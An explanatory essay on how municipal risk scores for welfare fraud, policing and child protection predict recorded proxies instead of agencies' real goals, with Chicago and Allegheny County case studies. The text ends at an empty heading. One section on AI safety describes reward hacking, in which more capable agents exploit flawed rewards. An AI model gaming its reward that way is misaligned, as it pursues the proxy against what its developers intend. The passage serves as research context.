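# Objective misspecification in municipal algorithms for welfare, policing and child services

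## What a city's risk score predicts and what the city wants

A municipal risk score is a number that a city or county computes from its records to decide which people, households or places its staff should look at first. Rotterdam scored benefit recipients to choose whom to investigate. Police departments in US cities have scored small areas by how likely crime was there, and Allegheny County, which surrounds Pittsburgh, scores families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect.

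Welfare agencies want fewer wrongful payments, police want less crime, and child services want safer children. Their records seldom measure these goals directly, but contain closely related outcomes, such as past fraud findings, crime reports and court orders placing children outside the home (removals). A statistical model can only learn to predict what the records contain, and the recorded outcome it learns to predict is called its target. Objective misspecification is a gap between an agency's goal and what its system predicts or optimises, wide enough to misdirect the system's decisions.

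### Three decisions, and why agencies wanted scores

Welfare offices pay benefits to more people than they can re-examine, so they have to choose whom to check. Rotterdam used a model for part of this choice. According to Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, the model picked out possibly unlawful benefits, and the city could then invite the recipients for a re-examination. The score did not itself stop payments. The auditors accepted that algorithms can make decisions faster and more effective, but they found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023), the journalist Todd Feathers reported that cities around the world and quite a few US states use similar fraud scores from private companies, and that in many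 places the public does not even know the inputs.

Police commanders have a fixed number of patrols to cover a whole city. Analysts have long mapped past crimes and marked the clusters, or "hot spots", by eye. Predictive policing software uses regression and more complex models to forecast where and when the risk of crime will be higher. *Predictive Policing*, a 2013 RAND guide for police departments by Perry, McInnis and colleagues, described the appeal as working "more proactively with limited resources". But it also reported that simple rules of thumb did nearly as well as the software on some tasks, and that small departments often had too little data for a sophisticated model.

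A child protection referral is a report to a hotline that a child may be neglected or abused. Staff either screen it in, which opens an investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. State law determines what happens to the most serious allegations, and staff have discretion over the rest. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) counts 116,436 discretionary referrals between April 2010 and May 2016, of which staff screened out 52%. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported more than 10,000 discretionary calls in 2016 and noted that they sometimes stem from poverty and do not necessarily indicate abuse. Screeners could already open a family's records from other county services, but reading the file of every parent, sibling and other adult in the home took time. The county also had no way to make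 staff weigh the records consistently, so a father's recent criminal court case might sway one decision and be overlooked in another.

An agency without a score relies on written rules or the judgment of its staff. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes the faults of both before criticizing predictive scores. Rule-makers seldom state their goals precisely or test whether the rules meet those goals, and they sort people into crude categories. Individual judgment is costly and inconsistent, and staff don't have to state what they are aiming for. To build a score, officials have to name a target, and the same formula is then applied to everyone. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on housing assistance as an example. Housing authorities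 put veterans ahead of households particularly burdened by rent, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they meant to. To train a model, they would have had to agree on an explicit target.

That is an advantage, though it mostly shifts the argument from which criteria to use to which target to predict. It also isn't limited to machine learning, since agencies could test their rules too, as Wang and colleagues point out. On a range of tasks, a well-designed formula that staff can work out by hand is about as accurate as a machine-learned model.

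### From past cases to a flagged case

The usual method is supervised learning. Analysts collect past cases with known outcomes. For each case they record the inputs X (age, months on benefit, earlier referrals) and a label, the value of the target Y, which could for example be 1 if investigators found fraud and 0 if they did not. A fitting procedure then searches for the function of X that best reproduces the labels. For a new case, this function estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the recorded outcome given the inputs.

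The agency ranks new cases by that estimate, picks a threshold, t, and responds to every case above it with a letter, a patrol or an investigation. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, trace the choice of t to either the budget or a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, neither of which comes from the data.

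*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y\* for the unobserved outcome that decision-makers care about and Y for its recorded proxy. In welfare, Y\* might be whether a recipient is knowingly drawing money they have no right to; in policing, whether a crime occurs, reported or not; in child protection, whether a child comes to harm. Building a model involves choosing Y to stand for Y\* and then fitting a function that predicts Y, two steps that are easy to confuse. Analysts can test the fit on past cases they held back, but they can't test the choice of proxy this way because no file contains Y\*. A model can therefore pass every standard accuracy test and still give poor predictions of what the agency cares about.

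Agencies themselves switch between describing the outcome a score predicts and the outcome they care about. On its current web page about the score, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County describes an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". In 2019 the county described the tool as predicting a later removal into foster care.

### The statistics, on 1,000 invented cases

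Suppose a city investigates all 1,000 of its benefit recipients once and compares the findings with its model's earlier flags. The recipients belong to two groups of 500.

| | Flagged, fraud found | Flagged, no fraud found | Not flagged, fraud found | Not flagged, no fraud found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 440 | 500 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 | 30 | 370 | 500 |
| All | 60 | 90 | 40 | 810 | 1,000 |

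The base rate is the share of a population in which the outcome occurs. Here it is 10% (100 of 1,000 people), with 6% in group A and 14% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, which is also 10% here (90 of 900). The share of flags that are wrong is much higher, at 60% (90 of 150). When the outcome is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

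Statistical parity requires that two groups be flagged at equal rates. This model fails it, flagging 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Flags are correct 40% of the time in both groups, yet the false positive rate is 6.4% in group A and 14% in group B, so an innocent member of group B is more than twice as likely to face a check. Better engineering does not remove this conflict. Wang and colleagues explain that when base rates differ, a score that means the same thing in both groups cannot guarantee them equal false positive rates.

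AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, regardless of the threshold for flagging them. It is the chance that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the flag is the only ranking available and a tie counts as half, the model in the table ranks 67,500 of 90,000 such pairs correctly. Its AUC is a respectable 0.75, even though 60% of its flags are wrong. The health-software company Epic advertised a similar AUC, 0.76 to 0.83, for a tool that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before a 2021 study measured 0.63. An AUC from the developer's data may not hold in another setting.

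### Four places where the goal and the system part

All of these figures concern Y. Suppose that 40 of the 100 fraud findings were honest mistakes on a form, and that the city's goal was to stop deliberate fraud. Every number in the table, including the AUC, stays the same, even though the model now partly detects people who struggle with forms. This problem comes from **the choice of Y**. Random recording errors mostly make a ranking less precise, but patterned errors are worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) warns that they may lead a model to do well on the proxy and badly on the true outcome. Arrests are the standard example, because many crimes go unseen and police choose whom to arrest for the ones they see. Agencies settle for such targets because, as Liu and colleagues observe, institutions collect most of their data to run their daily business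 rather than to make predictions. Better data would not help when people disagree about the goal, as they sometimes do. For example, a police force may want more speeding tickets when residents want safer roads.

A gap can also arise from **the cases for which Y is known**, because no city investigates everybody. If this one had investigated only the 150 people it flagged, its files would show 60 frauds among 150 people, an apparent base rate of 40% instead of 10%. The files would omit the 40 frauds it missed, and a new model trained on them would have data on two people from group B for every one from group A. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for the people whom earlier decisions singled out. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the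 decision process it is meant to improve. Rotterdam's training data, for example, covered only recipients whom the city had already re-examined, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

Even with a perfect forecast of Y\*, a city would still have to decide what action to attach to the score. Suppose one family has a 60% risk of harm, which a caseworker's visits would lower to 55%, and another has a 30% risk, which visits would lower to 10%. A risk score ranks the first family higher, but visits would lower the risk by four times as many percentage points for the second. In the notation of causal inference, Y(0) is the outcome without the intervention and Y(1) is the outcome with it. Risk targeting ranks people by the expected value of Y(0), but the benefit of acting depends on the difference between Y(1) and Y(0).

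Some economists have argued that many policy problems need only a forecast, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Wang and colleagues looked for such problems among real applications and found none. RAND lists the belief that accurate predictions automatically cut crime among the myths of predictive policing. The predictions might just send officers to places where they observe more offences and make more arrests. Liu and colleagues grant one fair argument for risk targeting, which is that an agency may want to serve those in greatest danger first, even if this somewhat reduces the total benefit. But that is a decision about the goal, and officials should make it openly.

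The last gap is that **acting on a prediction changes later data**. RAND depicts predictive policing as a cycle in which police use data to make a prediction, send patrols based on it, and collect the next round of data from the environment the patrols have altered. If officers record more crime wherever they go, the cycle becomes a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the records it later learns from. Interventions can hide a risk as well as exaggerate one. One hospital model learned that asthma patients were less likely than others to be readmitted, which was true because doctors had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that trusted the low score would withhold the care that had produced it. *Prediction, Performativity and Potential Outcomes* calls such predictions self-defeating and contrasts them with self-fulfilling ones, such as a high-risk score that helps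 keep a jobseeker out of work. Allegheny County's model builders acknowledged the underlying difficulty that no data exist on children whom the authorities left entirely alone after a referral.

### The same gap in AI safety

AI safety researchers call this problem reward misspecification. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses r\* for what developers actually want and a separate symbol for the proxy reward that training optimises, which developers build from human ratings or automatic checks. These correspond to Y\* and Y. The reward is misspecified whenever the proxy ranks outputs differently from r\*. Both fields appeal to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once people aim for it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants: selecting the highest scorers partly selects noise; the link between measure and goal can break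 at extreme values; acting on the measure may leave the goal unchanged; and other people may game the measure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) takes from this literature the finding that the gap between proxy and goal grows with the pressure to optimise and comes from the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. This finding also applies to cities, where a model is fitted to the labels its builders gave it and the gap can arise without anyone meaning harm.

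The comparison is weaker on where the pressure comes from. Much of the safety work concerns agents that act, collect reward and adjust. In experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, which *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises, more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, and past a certain capability the true reward dropped sharply. A city's model is typically a regression or a collection of decision trees fitted to a table of old cases. It does not search for loopholes, and making it more accurate will not lead it to manufacture fraud findings. The pressure comes from the institution around it: investigators follow the scores, their findings become the next training data, and residents who work out what raises a score may change their behaviour to avoid it.

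## Deciding what the prediction is for

Before an agency builds a risk score, its officials should write down which decision the score will inform, what staff will do when a score is high, and what change that action should cause. A child protection agency might write that it is deciding which families to offer home visits, that a high score leads to weekly visits for six months, and that the visits should reduce injuries to children over two years. Officials can settle these points without a model, and Liu and colleagues advise agencies to do so with the people concerned before anyone looks at data. Analysts with plenty of data are tempted to start instead by training models on whatever outcomes the files contain, and to go ahead if one is accurate enough.

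### Risk and the benefit of acting

As with the two families in the previous section, the people at highest risk are not always the ones an action helps most. To see how this can matter across a caseload, suppose the agency can visit 100 of 200 eligible families. For half of the families, the risk that a child comes to harm is 50%, and visits lower it by only 2 percentage points, perhaps because a visitor can't help with these families' problems. For the other half, the risk is 20%, and visits lower it by 10 percentage points.

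| Who gets the visits | Harms, 50%-risk families | Harms, 20%-risk families | All harms | Harms prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| The 50%-risk families | 48 | 20 | 68 | 2 |
| The 20%-risk families | 50 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

Using a perfect risk model to visit the highest-risk families first would send every visit to the 50%-risk families and prevent 2 harms, while visiting the lowest-risk families first would prevent 10. Greater accuracy would not help, because the model already predicts every family's risk correctly.

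In the earlier notation, ranking by risk means visiting the families with the highest E[Y(0) | X], and ranking by benefit means visiting those with the highest E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. The builders of many real systems instead fit E[Y | X] to all past cases, whatever help each person received, so the scores mix the risk of people who were helped with the risk of people who weren't. Such scores also go out of date when the help changes. Liu and colleagues cite the term "zombie predictions" for bail scores that overestimate risk because the training records predate services that cut rearrests.

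The two rankings sometimes agree. If visits halved every family's risk, they would prevent 25 harms among the 50%-risk families and 10 among the others, and ranking by risk would be correct. To choose between the rankings, an agency has to find out whom the action helps most. A US unemployment programme scored claimants by how long they were likely to stay on benefits and required high scorers to attend employment services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues found that the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, which contains Chicago, officials recommended supervised release for defendants with a high risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, but the effect also differed by race, so defendants with the same risk could benefit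 by quite different amounts.

Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody sees the same family both with and without a visit. To estimate it from old records, analysts need similar families, some visited and some not. They also have to assume that one family's visit doesn't affect another family's outcome, and that caseworkers didn't choose whom to visit for reasons missing from the file. A caseworker breaks that last assumption by going first to parents who sounded desperate on the phone, if the file doesn't record how they sounded. Randomised trials avoid this selection problem, but they take time, and an agency may have no evidence of benefit to use at the start.

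Another practical reason to rank by risk is that an action may work so well that differences in benefit hardly matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles County programme that uses records from several public services to predict who will become homeless and offers those people a large sum to spend on their most pressing needs. If the money nearly always keeps people housed, a forecast is enough to decide who should receive it, but this reasoning requires evidence that the money works that well.

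### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2012 the Chicago police began using statistical models to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that federal grants for the work totaled $3.8 million. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions, five of them called the Strategic Subject List.

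The outcome the list predicted changed over time. The first version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. It used two counts covering five years: how often police had arrested the person with someone who later became a homicide victim, and how often they had arrested the person with someone who had shared an arrest with such a victim. Later versions predicted whether, within 18 months, a person would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. Their inputs included age at latest arrest, past shooting injuries and arrests for violence or illegal weapons.

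Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version for RAND. In March 2013 the police sent district commanders a list of 426 people, which headquarters staff had adjusted using their own intelligence. Commanders were told only to tailor their response to each person and to use the department's existing gang violence programmes where possible. The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where headquarters held commanders to account. More than two-thirds did not mention the list. In most districts officers probably just had more contact with the people listed, by visiting their homes or approaching them if they happened to see them. In one district the commander or a deputy visited people with a non-profit worker to warn them that they were in danger.

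To estimate the list's effect, the researchers compared people on it with people who had similar scores but had been left off, weighting the second group to resemble the first in age, arrests and other recorded traits. Over the following year, people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun before the list came out. The only clear difference related to gun violence was that police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting.

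That last figure rests on nine arrests, against five in the matched group, so its exact size means little. The likely explanation is that police used a model of who might be killed as a source of leads. Chicago police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at the people on the list as possible suspects. The researchers doubted that the list had caused extra shootings but could not rule it out, partly because four of the nine records lacked the date of the shooting.

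The forecast identified people at high risk but missed nearly all of the city's homicide victims. About 0.7% of the people on the list died by homicide within a year, over 200 times the rate among residents with no criminal record. Those deaths were only 3 of the city's 405 homicides, so even perfect protection for everyone on the list would have prevented only three deaths. Later versions were better. According to the developers, 29% of the top 400 people were involved in gun violence over 18 months. But commanders still needed to know what to do about the people listed, and Saunders and colleagues found that the pilot had not separated those who were a threat to others from those who were only in danger themselves.

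The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that this confusion continued after the pilot. The Chicago Police Department used scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", which it described as a way to connect people at risk with social services. But police orders also listed the scores as a possible criterion for a programme of enhanced prosecution, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Even a custom notification could lead to harsher charges after a later arrest. Several senior officers believed that the models were meant only for the notifications. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data confirmed this for only 16.3%.

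By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. The system scored everyone arrested at least once in a four-year period, whether or not they were convicted. It was meant to find likely victims, but it left out victims who had never been arrested because the police had no unique identifier for them. Someone arrested for speeding could therefore have a score while someone recovering from a gunshot wound did not.

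The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. When RAND published its findings on version 1, the police replied that they were already using version 5. They shut the programme down on November 1, 2019, a month after the grant ended. They had not planned to fund it themselves, nor had they obtained the algorithm from the university. The timing suggests that the loss of funding influenced the decision more than the evaluation, which had been public for three years. Karen Sheley of the ACLU of Illinois said the police should never have used the scores.

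Another programme in Chicago started from a defined action. Police and community partners invited members of selected gang factions to hour-long meetings to warn them about the consequences of further shootings. People chose whom to invite, without using a predictive model. *Changing the Street Dynamic* (Papachristos and Kirk, 2015) estimated that shooting by these factions fell by 23% in the following year compared with similar factions, and gunshot injuries among their members by 32%. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of factions may have differed in ways the researchers could not see.

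In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022) use Chicago police records to predict who will be shot within 18 months. They propose using the predictions for social services rather than law enforcement. They chose not to predict arrests for shootings, because many shootings lead to no arrest and police bias may affect who gets arrested for the rest. Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk became shooting victims. A service that halved that risk could cost up to $190,900 per person and still pay for itself.

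Heller and colleagues predict Y(0), but say that services should ideally go to the people they help most. They would predict risk first to find out who those people are. Shootings are so rare that a trial among people at ordinary risk would have almost no shootings to prevent. Even moving from the top 1% of predicted risk to the next 1% raises the number of participants needed to detect a halving of risk by 61%. An earlier version of the model helped to find men for READI Chicago, which offered an 18-month job together with cognitive behavioural therapy. Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, studied the programme in a randomised trial of 2,456 men, so a high score led to an offer that researchers could describe and test. Like the police list, the model cannot score people without enough of a police record. It produced no prediction for 22% of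 Black male shooting victims and for at least half of the victims in other groups.

### The case against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like Chicago's are typical. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition excludes forecasts of where crime will happen and rules that officials write by hand. They drew 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, picked eight consequential ones, including Allegheny County's tool, and checked each against seven objections. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case.

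The previous section covered four of these objections. One is that training data may not match the people a system will score. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so thresholds that seemed sensible in theory led courts to detain too many people.

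They also doubt that anyone can predict individual lives very well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used thousands of facts about children and their families to predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades, and complex models did about as well as simple ones with a few inputs. Similarly, a linear model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137.

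The remaining objections concern the people being scored. To challenge a decision, a person needs an explanation, access to the data and someone with the power to correct errors in it, and the staff time this takes reduces the savings that developers promise. People also change their behaviour in response to scores. A proposed formula for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients likely to live longest after a transplant, which would have given younger patients whose kidneys were failing less reason to protect them. That was one reason the proposal failed.

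Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that a system avoids these faults before anyone uses it, instead of leaving critics to prove harm afterwards. Their suggested alternatives include a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and broad categories like those that US authorities used for the first COVID-19 vaccines. Those categories reflected risk, mainly through age, but also let officials give health workers early access on the grounds that they deserved it. The public could understand and debate the categories.

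The evidence shows more clearly that the objections recur than how often they are strong enough to reject a system. Wang and colleagues collected them from past controversies and applied them to prominent systems, and many entries in their table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Several objections also apply to human staff. A caseworker reading a file also predicts a family's future, usually without knowing whether a visit will help.

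### The case for statistical prediction

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews a century of comparisons between statistical rules and expert judgment. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors and summed the points. Of the men his method marked as likely to succeed on parole, 86% did, compared with 85% and 80% for two prison psychiatrists. Of those it marked as likely to violate parole, 51% did, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected more such studies in a 1954 book and concluded that statistical prediction was seldom worse than expert judgment and often much better. A review in 2000 covered 136 comparisons. Mechanical rules were clearly more accurate in 46%, the two methods were about even in 48%, and human judgment was clearly better in under 6%.

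Recht thinks the result follows almost by definition from how researchers score predictions. Take 100 people with identical records, 30 of whom will go on to reoffend. A rule that predicts "no" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who picks 30 people as future reoffenders on an uninformative hunch will be right 58 times on average. To beat the rule, the expert needs to know something that isn't in the record. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema nearly every Friday but has just broken his leg. Experts do notice such things, but apparently not often enough to raise their average. The argument applies only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and methods are judged by their average success. Recht also warns that relying on such rules can erode staff expertise and displace their discretion.

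This is a strong argument against replacing a score with unaided guesses about the same outcome, but it doesn't settle whether acting on the score does any good. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this point about medicine. Psychologists compared doctors' risk assessments with those of statistical rules, but better assessments do not by themselves prove that patients fare better when doctors must follow guidelines. A guess about each person is also not the only alternative to a score. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the written rules and priority categories that an agency would otherwise apply, and a city should compare its model with those as well.

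Another option is to help whole schools or neighbourhoods. A Wisconsin study of a school dropout score found that predicting each student's risk brought no improvement over targeting at a broader level. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals beats choosing groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. But *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) found that targeting individuals still had significant value in a highly segregated city, where targeting neighbourhoods might have been expected to work nearly as well. Cities will have to check locally which approach works better.

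Meehl's evidence concerns whether human judgment or a statistical rule better predicts a recorded outcome, while Wang and colleagues focus mostly on how an agency uses the prediction. Their presumption against a system is right when a high score brings a burden, when nobody has shown that the action works, or when the people affected can't contest it. Chicago's list had all of these faults, and a better forecast would have fixed none of them. Recht's case for statistical rules is stronger when an agency has to choose among people anyway, the recorded outcome is close to the goal, and a mistaken choice does little damage. Offering a job and therapy to men at high risk of being shot comes much closer to meeting these conditions. Liu and colleagues propose treating the introduction of a score as a change of policy and judging it by its effect on people's outcomes, and both sides can test that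 effect.

### Questions to answer before opening the data

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that agencies discuss and document whether a prediction task is legitimate at all, and Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions for challenging or defending a system. For a city, a written specification should answer at least these:

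1. Which decision will the score inform, who makes that decision, and how do they make it now?
2. What will staff do when a score is high, and which other uses are forbidden? Chicago needed an answer that covered prosecutors and arrest reports as well as social services.
3. What should the action change, for whom, and by when?
4. What evidence shows that the action causes this change, and do the people at highest risk gain the most? If nobody knows, the city should run a trial first or state openly that it is ranking people by need.
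5. Does everyone with the predicted outcome need the same response? Likely victims and likely offenders usually do not, so one score should not cover both.
6. Who will have no score, or a misleading one, because the city holds few records on them?
7. Would a simple formula, a priority category, a lottery or help for a whole neighbourhood do as well?
8. How will people learn that they have a score, and who can correct a mistake in it?
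9. What result would lead the city to stop, and who has the authority to stop it?

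## Choosing an outcome to predict: child removals in Allegheny County

Allegheny County decided how it would use its score before it chose what the score would predict. In 2014 the county invited researchers to propose uses for its linked records, and it hired a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. They considered scoring every child at birth, but in mid-2015 they decided to score families only when someone reported them to the hotline, and to use the score only to decide whether to screen the referral in. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool went into use in August 2016.

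The builders wanted the score to add to the judgment of screeners, who concentrate on the allegation in front of them. So the builders chose to predict what Allegheny County calls "long arc" risk, over the two years after the call. They listed three things that any child protection agency wants to prevent: further abuse and neglect, further involvement with the agency, and deaths or near-deaths. They then had to find an outcome in the files that could stand in for these.

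### The candidates

The builders weighed four recorded outcomes as targets. They used a fifth, injuries treated in hospital, only to check the finished model.

| Outcome | Whose decision puts it on record | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Death or near-death from maltreatment | Doctors and official reviewers | Too few cases |
| Injury treated in hospital | Doctors | Many injuries are accidents, and neglect may cause none |
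| Confirmed ("substantiated") abuse or neglect | The agency's investigators | No meaningful definition for discretionary referrals |
| Re-referral | Anyone who calls the hotline | A call is only an allegation |
| Removal | Caseworkers and a judge | Depends on the agency's own choices and can take years to appear |

Deaths and near-deaths are the outcomes closest to the goal. Between April 2010 and February 2015 the county took calls about 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days later. Staff had screened out 10 of them. Those 10 cases are a strong reason for better screening, but 21 cases are too few to fit a model with hundreds of inputs.

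Investigators' findings were hard to use as the outcome because they did not mean the same thing in every case. Pennsylvania requires a formal determination when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, but for discretionary referrals the builders found no very meaningful definition of a confirmed case. A confirmed case is also hard to define nationally. Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023), in *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's Overestimation of Utility and Risk*, note that agencies investigate more than three million US children a year, mostly over "neglect", a word broad enough to cover the effects of poverty. Most of those investigations close without a finding.

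Re-referrals were common, with 49% of the children reported again within two years. The agency doesn't control whether a teacher or neighbour calls, so this outcome depends less on the agency's own decisions than a finding or a removal does. Removals were less common, at 9% within two years, but still gave the builders thousands of examples. The builders reasoned that staff who remove a child from the home must have been very worried about the child's safety.

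Removal is also slow to measure, because analysts must wait two years after a referral to know whether a court removed the child in that time. A model that the county launched in 2016 therefore had to learn from referrals made no later than 2014, and Pennsylvania widened its definitions of maltreatment and its duty to report at the end of 2014.

### Version 1: two outcomes behind one number

The first version of the tool predicted both re-referral and removal. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) explains that every child on a referral received two scores from 1 to 20, one for the risk of removal within two years if staff screened the referral in and one for the risk of re-referral within two years if they screened it out. The idea was that staff were right to screen out a child if nobody called about that child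 again, and to screen one in if the danger was serious enough that a removal might follow.

The tool's builders knew that better screening could either raise or lower the removal rate among screened-in children. Courts removed 13% of the children whom staff had screened in and 5% of those they had screened out. Better screening should lower the first figure if investigations prevent harm, but raise it if many removals are inevitable, because investigators would then be looking at the right families. The builders mostly took the second view and treated a high chance of removal as a sign of concentrated risk and need.

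Here the intervention is the investigation. The removal model roughly estimates Y(1), what happens to a family that the county investigates, while the re-referral model estimates a version of Y(0), what happens if the county does not investigate. Neither model estimates the effect of an investigation, and subtracting one estimate from the other would not give that effect, because the two models predict different outcomes.

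The team worked from 76,964 records, each pairing one child with one referral, and tested more than 800 variables. They dropped variables with weak statistical associations, then refitted the models on 50 random samples and dropped more. This left 112 variables across the two models. The team described their cut-offs for dropping variables as "rather arbitrary". They also tried including race, which the county would have allowed if it had substantially improved accuracy, and found that it did not.

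Screeners saw only one number, the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral. In Allegheny County's example of two siblings, the older scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, the younger scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. The screener can't tell whether that score is for a removal or another phone call, which are very different events with very different base rates.

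### Why the county dropped re-referral

In December 2018 the county replaced this with version 2, which predicts only removal. It gave four reasons.

High re-referral scores could come from custody disputes or other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. A parent who reports an ex-partner five times raises the chance of a sixth report whether or not the child is in danger.

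The county also found that incoming referrals were the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted future referrals tended to overrepresent Black children. The re-referral model was also less accurate for Black children, with an AUC of 0.69 in the builders' first tests, compared with 0.75 for other children.

Screeners also came to see the referrals that scored high on the re-referral model as less and less in need of investigation. Finally, when the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to what the removal model already showed.

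The hospital comparison is the best of these reasons because it relies on evidence from outside the child protection system. Agreement with screeners is a weaker reason, since the county had bought the tool partly because it thought their decisions were inconsistent. The complaint about race also applies to removals, though perhaps less strongly. Black children in the county were more likely than white children to be the subject of a call, and after a call they were more likely to be investigated and removed from their homes.

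Dropping re-referral removed the only part of the score that described what happens after staff close a referral without investigating. The county's report does not discuss this side effect. Version 2 estimates how often investigated families later have a child removed, and screeners use that estimate to decide whether to investigate.

### How the builders trained and tested version 2

For version 2, the builders extracted 82,211 child-referral records, covering 46,507 children, from April 2010 to July 2014. They trained and tested the model only on the 45,801 records in which staff had screened the child in, leaving out the other 36,410. This is a case of selective labels, although the county did know which of the screened-out children courts later removed. Those children had not gone through an initial investigation, so their outcomes are not comparable. The finished tool nevertheless scores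 every discretionary referral, including the kinds that staff used to screen out.

The builders fitted the model to 32,224 of the records and held back 13,577 for testing. Each record had 451 possible inputs, x₁ to x₄₅₁, and a label y, which was 1 if a removal followed within two years and 0 if not. They chose LASSO, a form of regression that discards inputs which contribute little. As in ordinary logistic regression, the predicted probability is

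p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₄₅₁x₄₅₁))).

The fitting procedure then looks for the weights β that make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(|β₁| + … + |β₄₅₁|).

The first term is large when the predictions miss the labels. The second adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, so an input is kept only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer inputs. The builders tried a range of values and chose the largest whose AUC was within one standard error of the best. This kept 126 inputs, including the child's age, earlier referrals, the months parents had spent in the county jail and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, had paid for the birth.

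On the held-back records, the LASSO model had an AUC of 0.760. Two more complicated methods, a random forest and XGBoost, had AUCs of 0.763 and 0.758. Ordinary logistic regression reached only 0.640. Since the three best methods were practically tied, the county picked the one its staff could most easily install and debug.

The builders converted the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20, each covering 5% of the child-referral records. Within two years, courts had removed about 55% of the children in the test data who scored 20. Version 2 also flags a referral as high-risk if any child on it scores above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger. That rule flagged 24% of test referrals. Fewer than half of the flagged referrals ended in the removal of at least one child (the county's report gives both 43% and 48%), and the rule missed about 46% of the referrals that did end in a removal.

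Version 1 had a slightly higher reported AUC, 0.769 to 0.783 according to the county's second report. The builders later found that this was too high. When dividing the data into training and test sets, they had kept each child's records together but had not always kept siblings together. Siblings share parents, and therefore many of their inputs and probably often their outcomes, so the model had in effect been trained on some of the test families. The error did not change how the tool worked. For version 2, the builders kept all the children on a referral in the same set.

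Version 2 was slightly less accurate for Black children, with an AUC of 0.744 against 0.774 for others. The builders also found that, among children with high scores, removal was somewhat more common for Black children, and concluded that the model scored other children too high. That conclusion follows if removals accurately reflect danger to the child. But if courts and caseworkers remove Black children more readily in similar circumstances, the same pattern would appear even in a model that ranked every child correctly by danger.

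### Later versions, and the word "harm"

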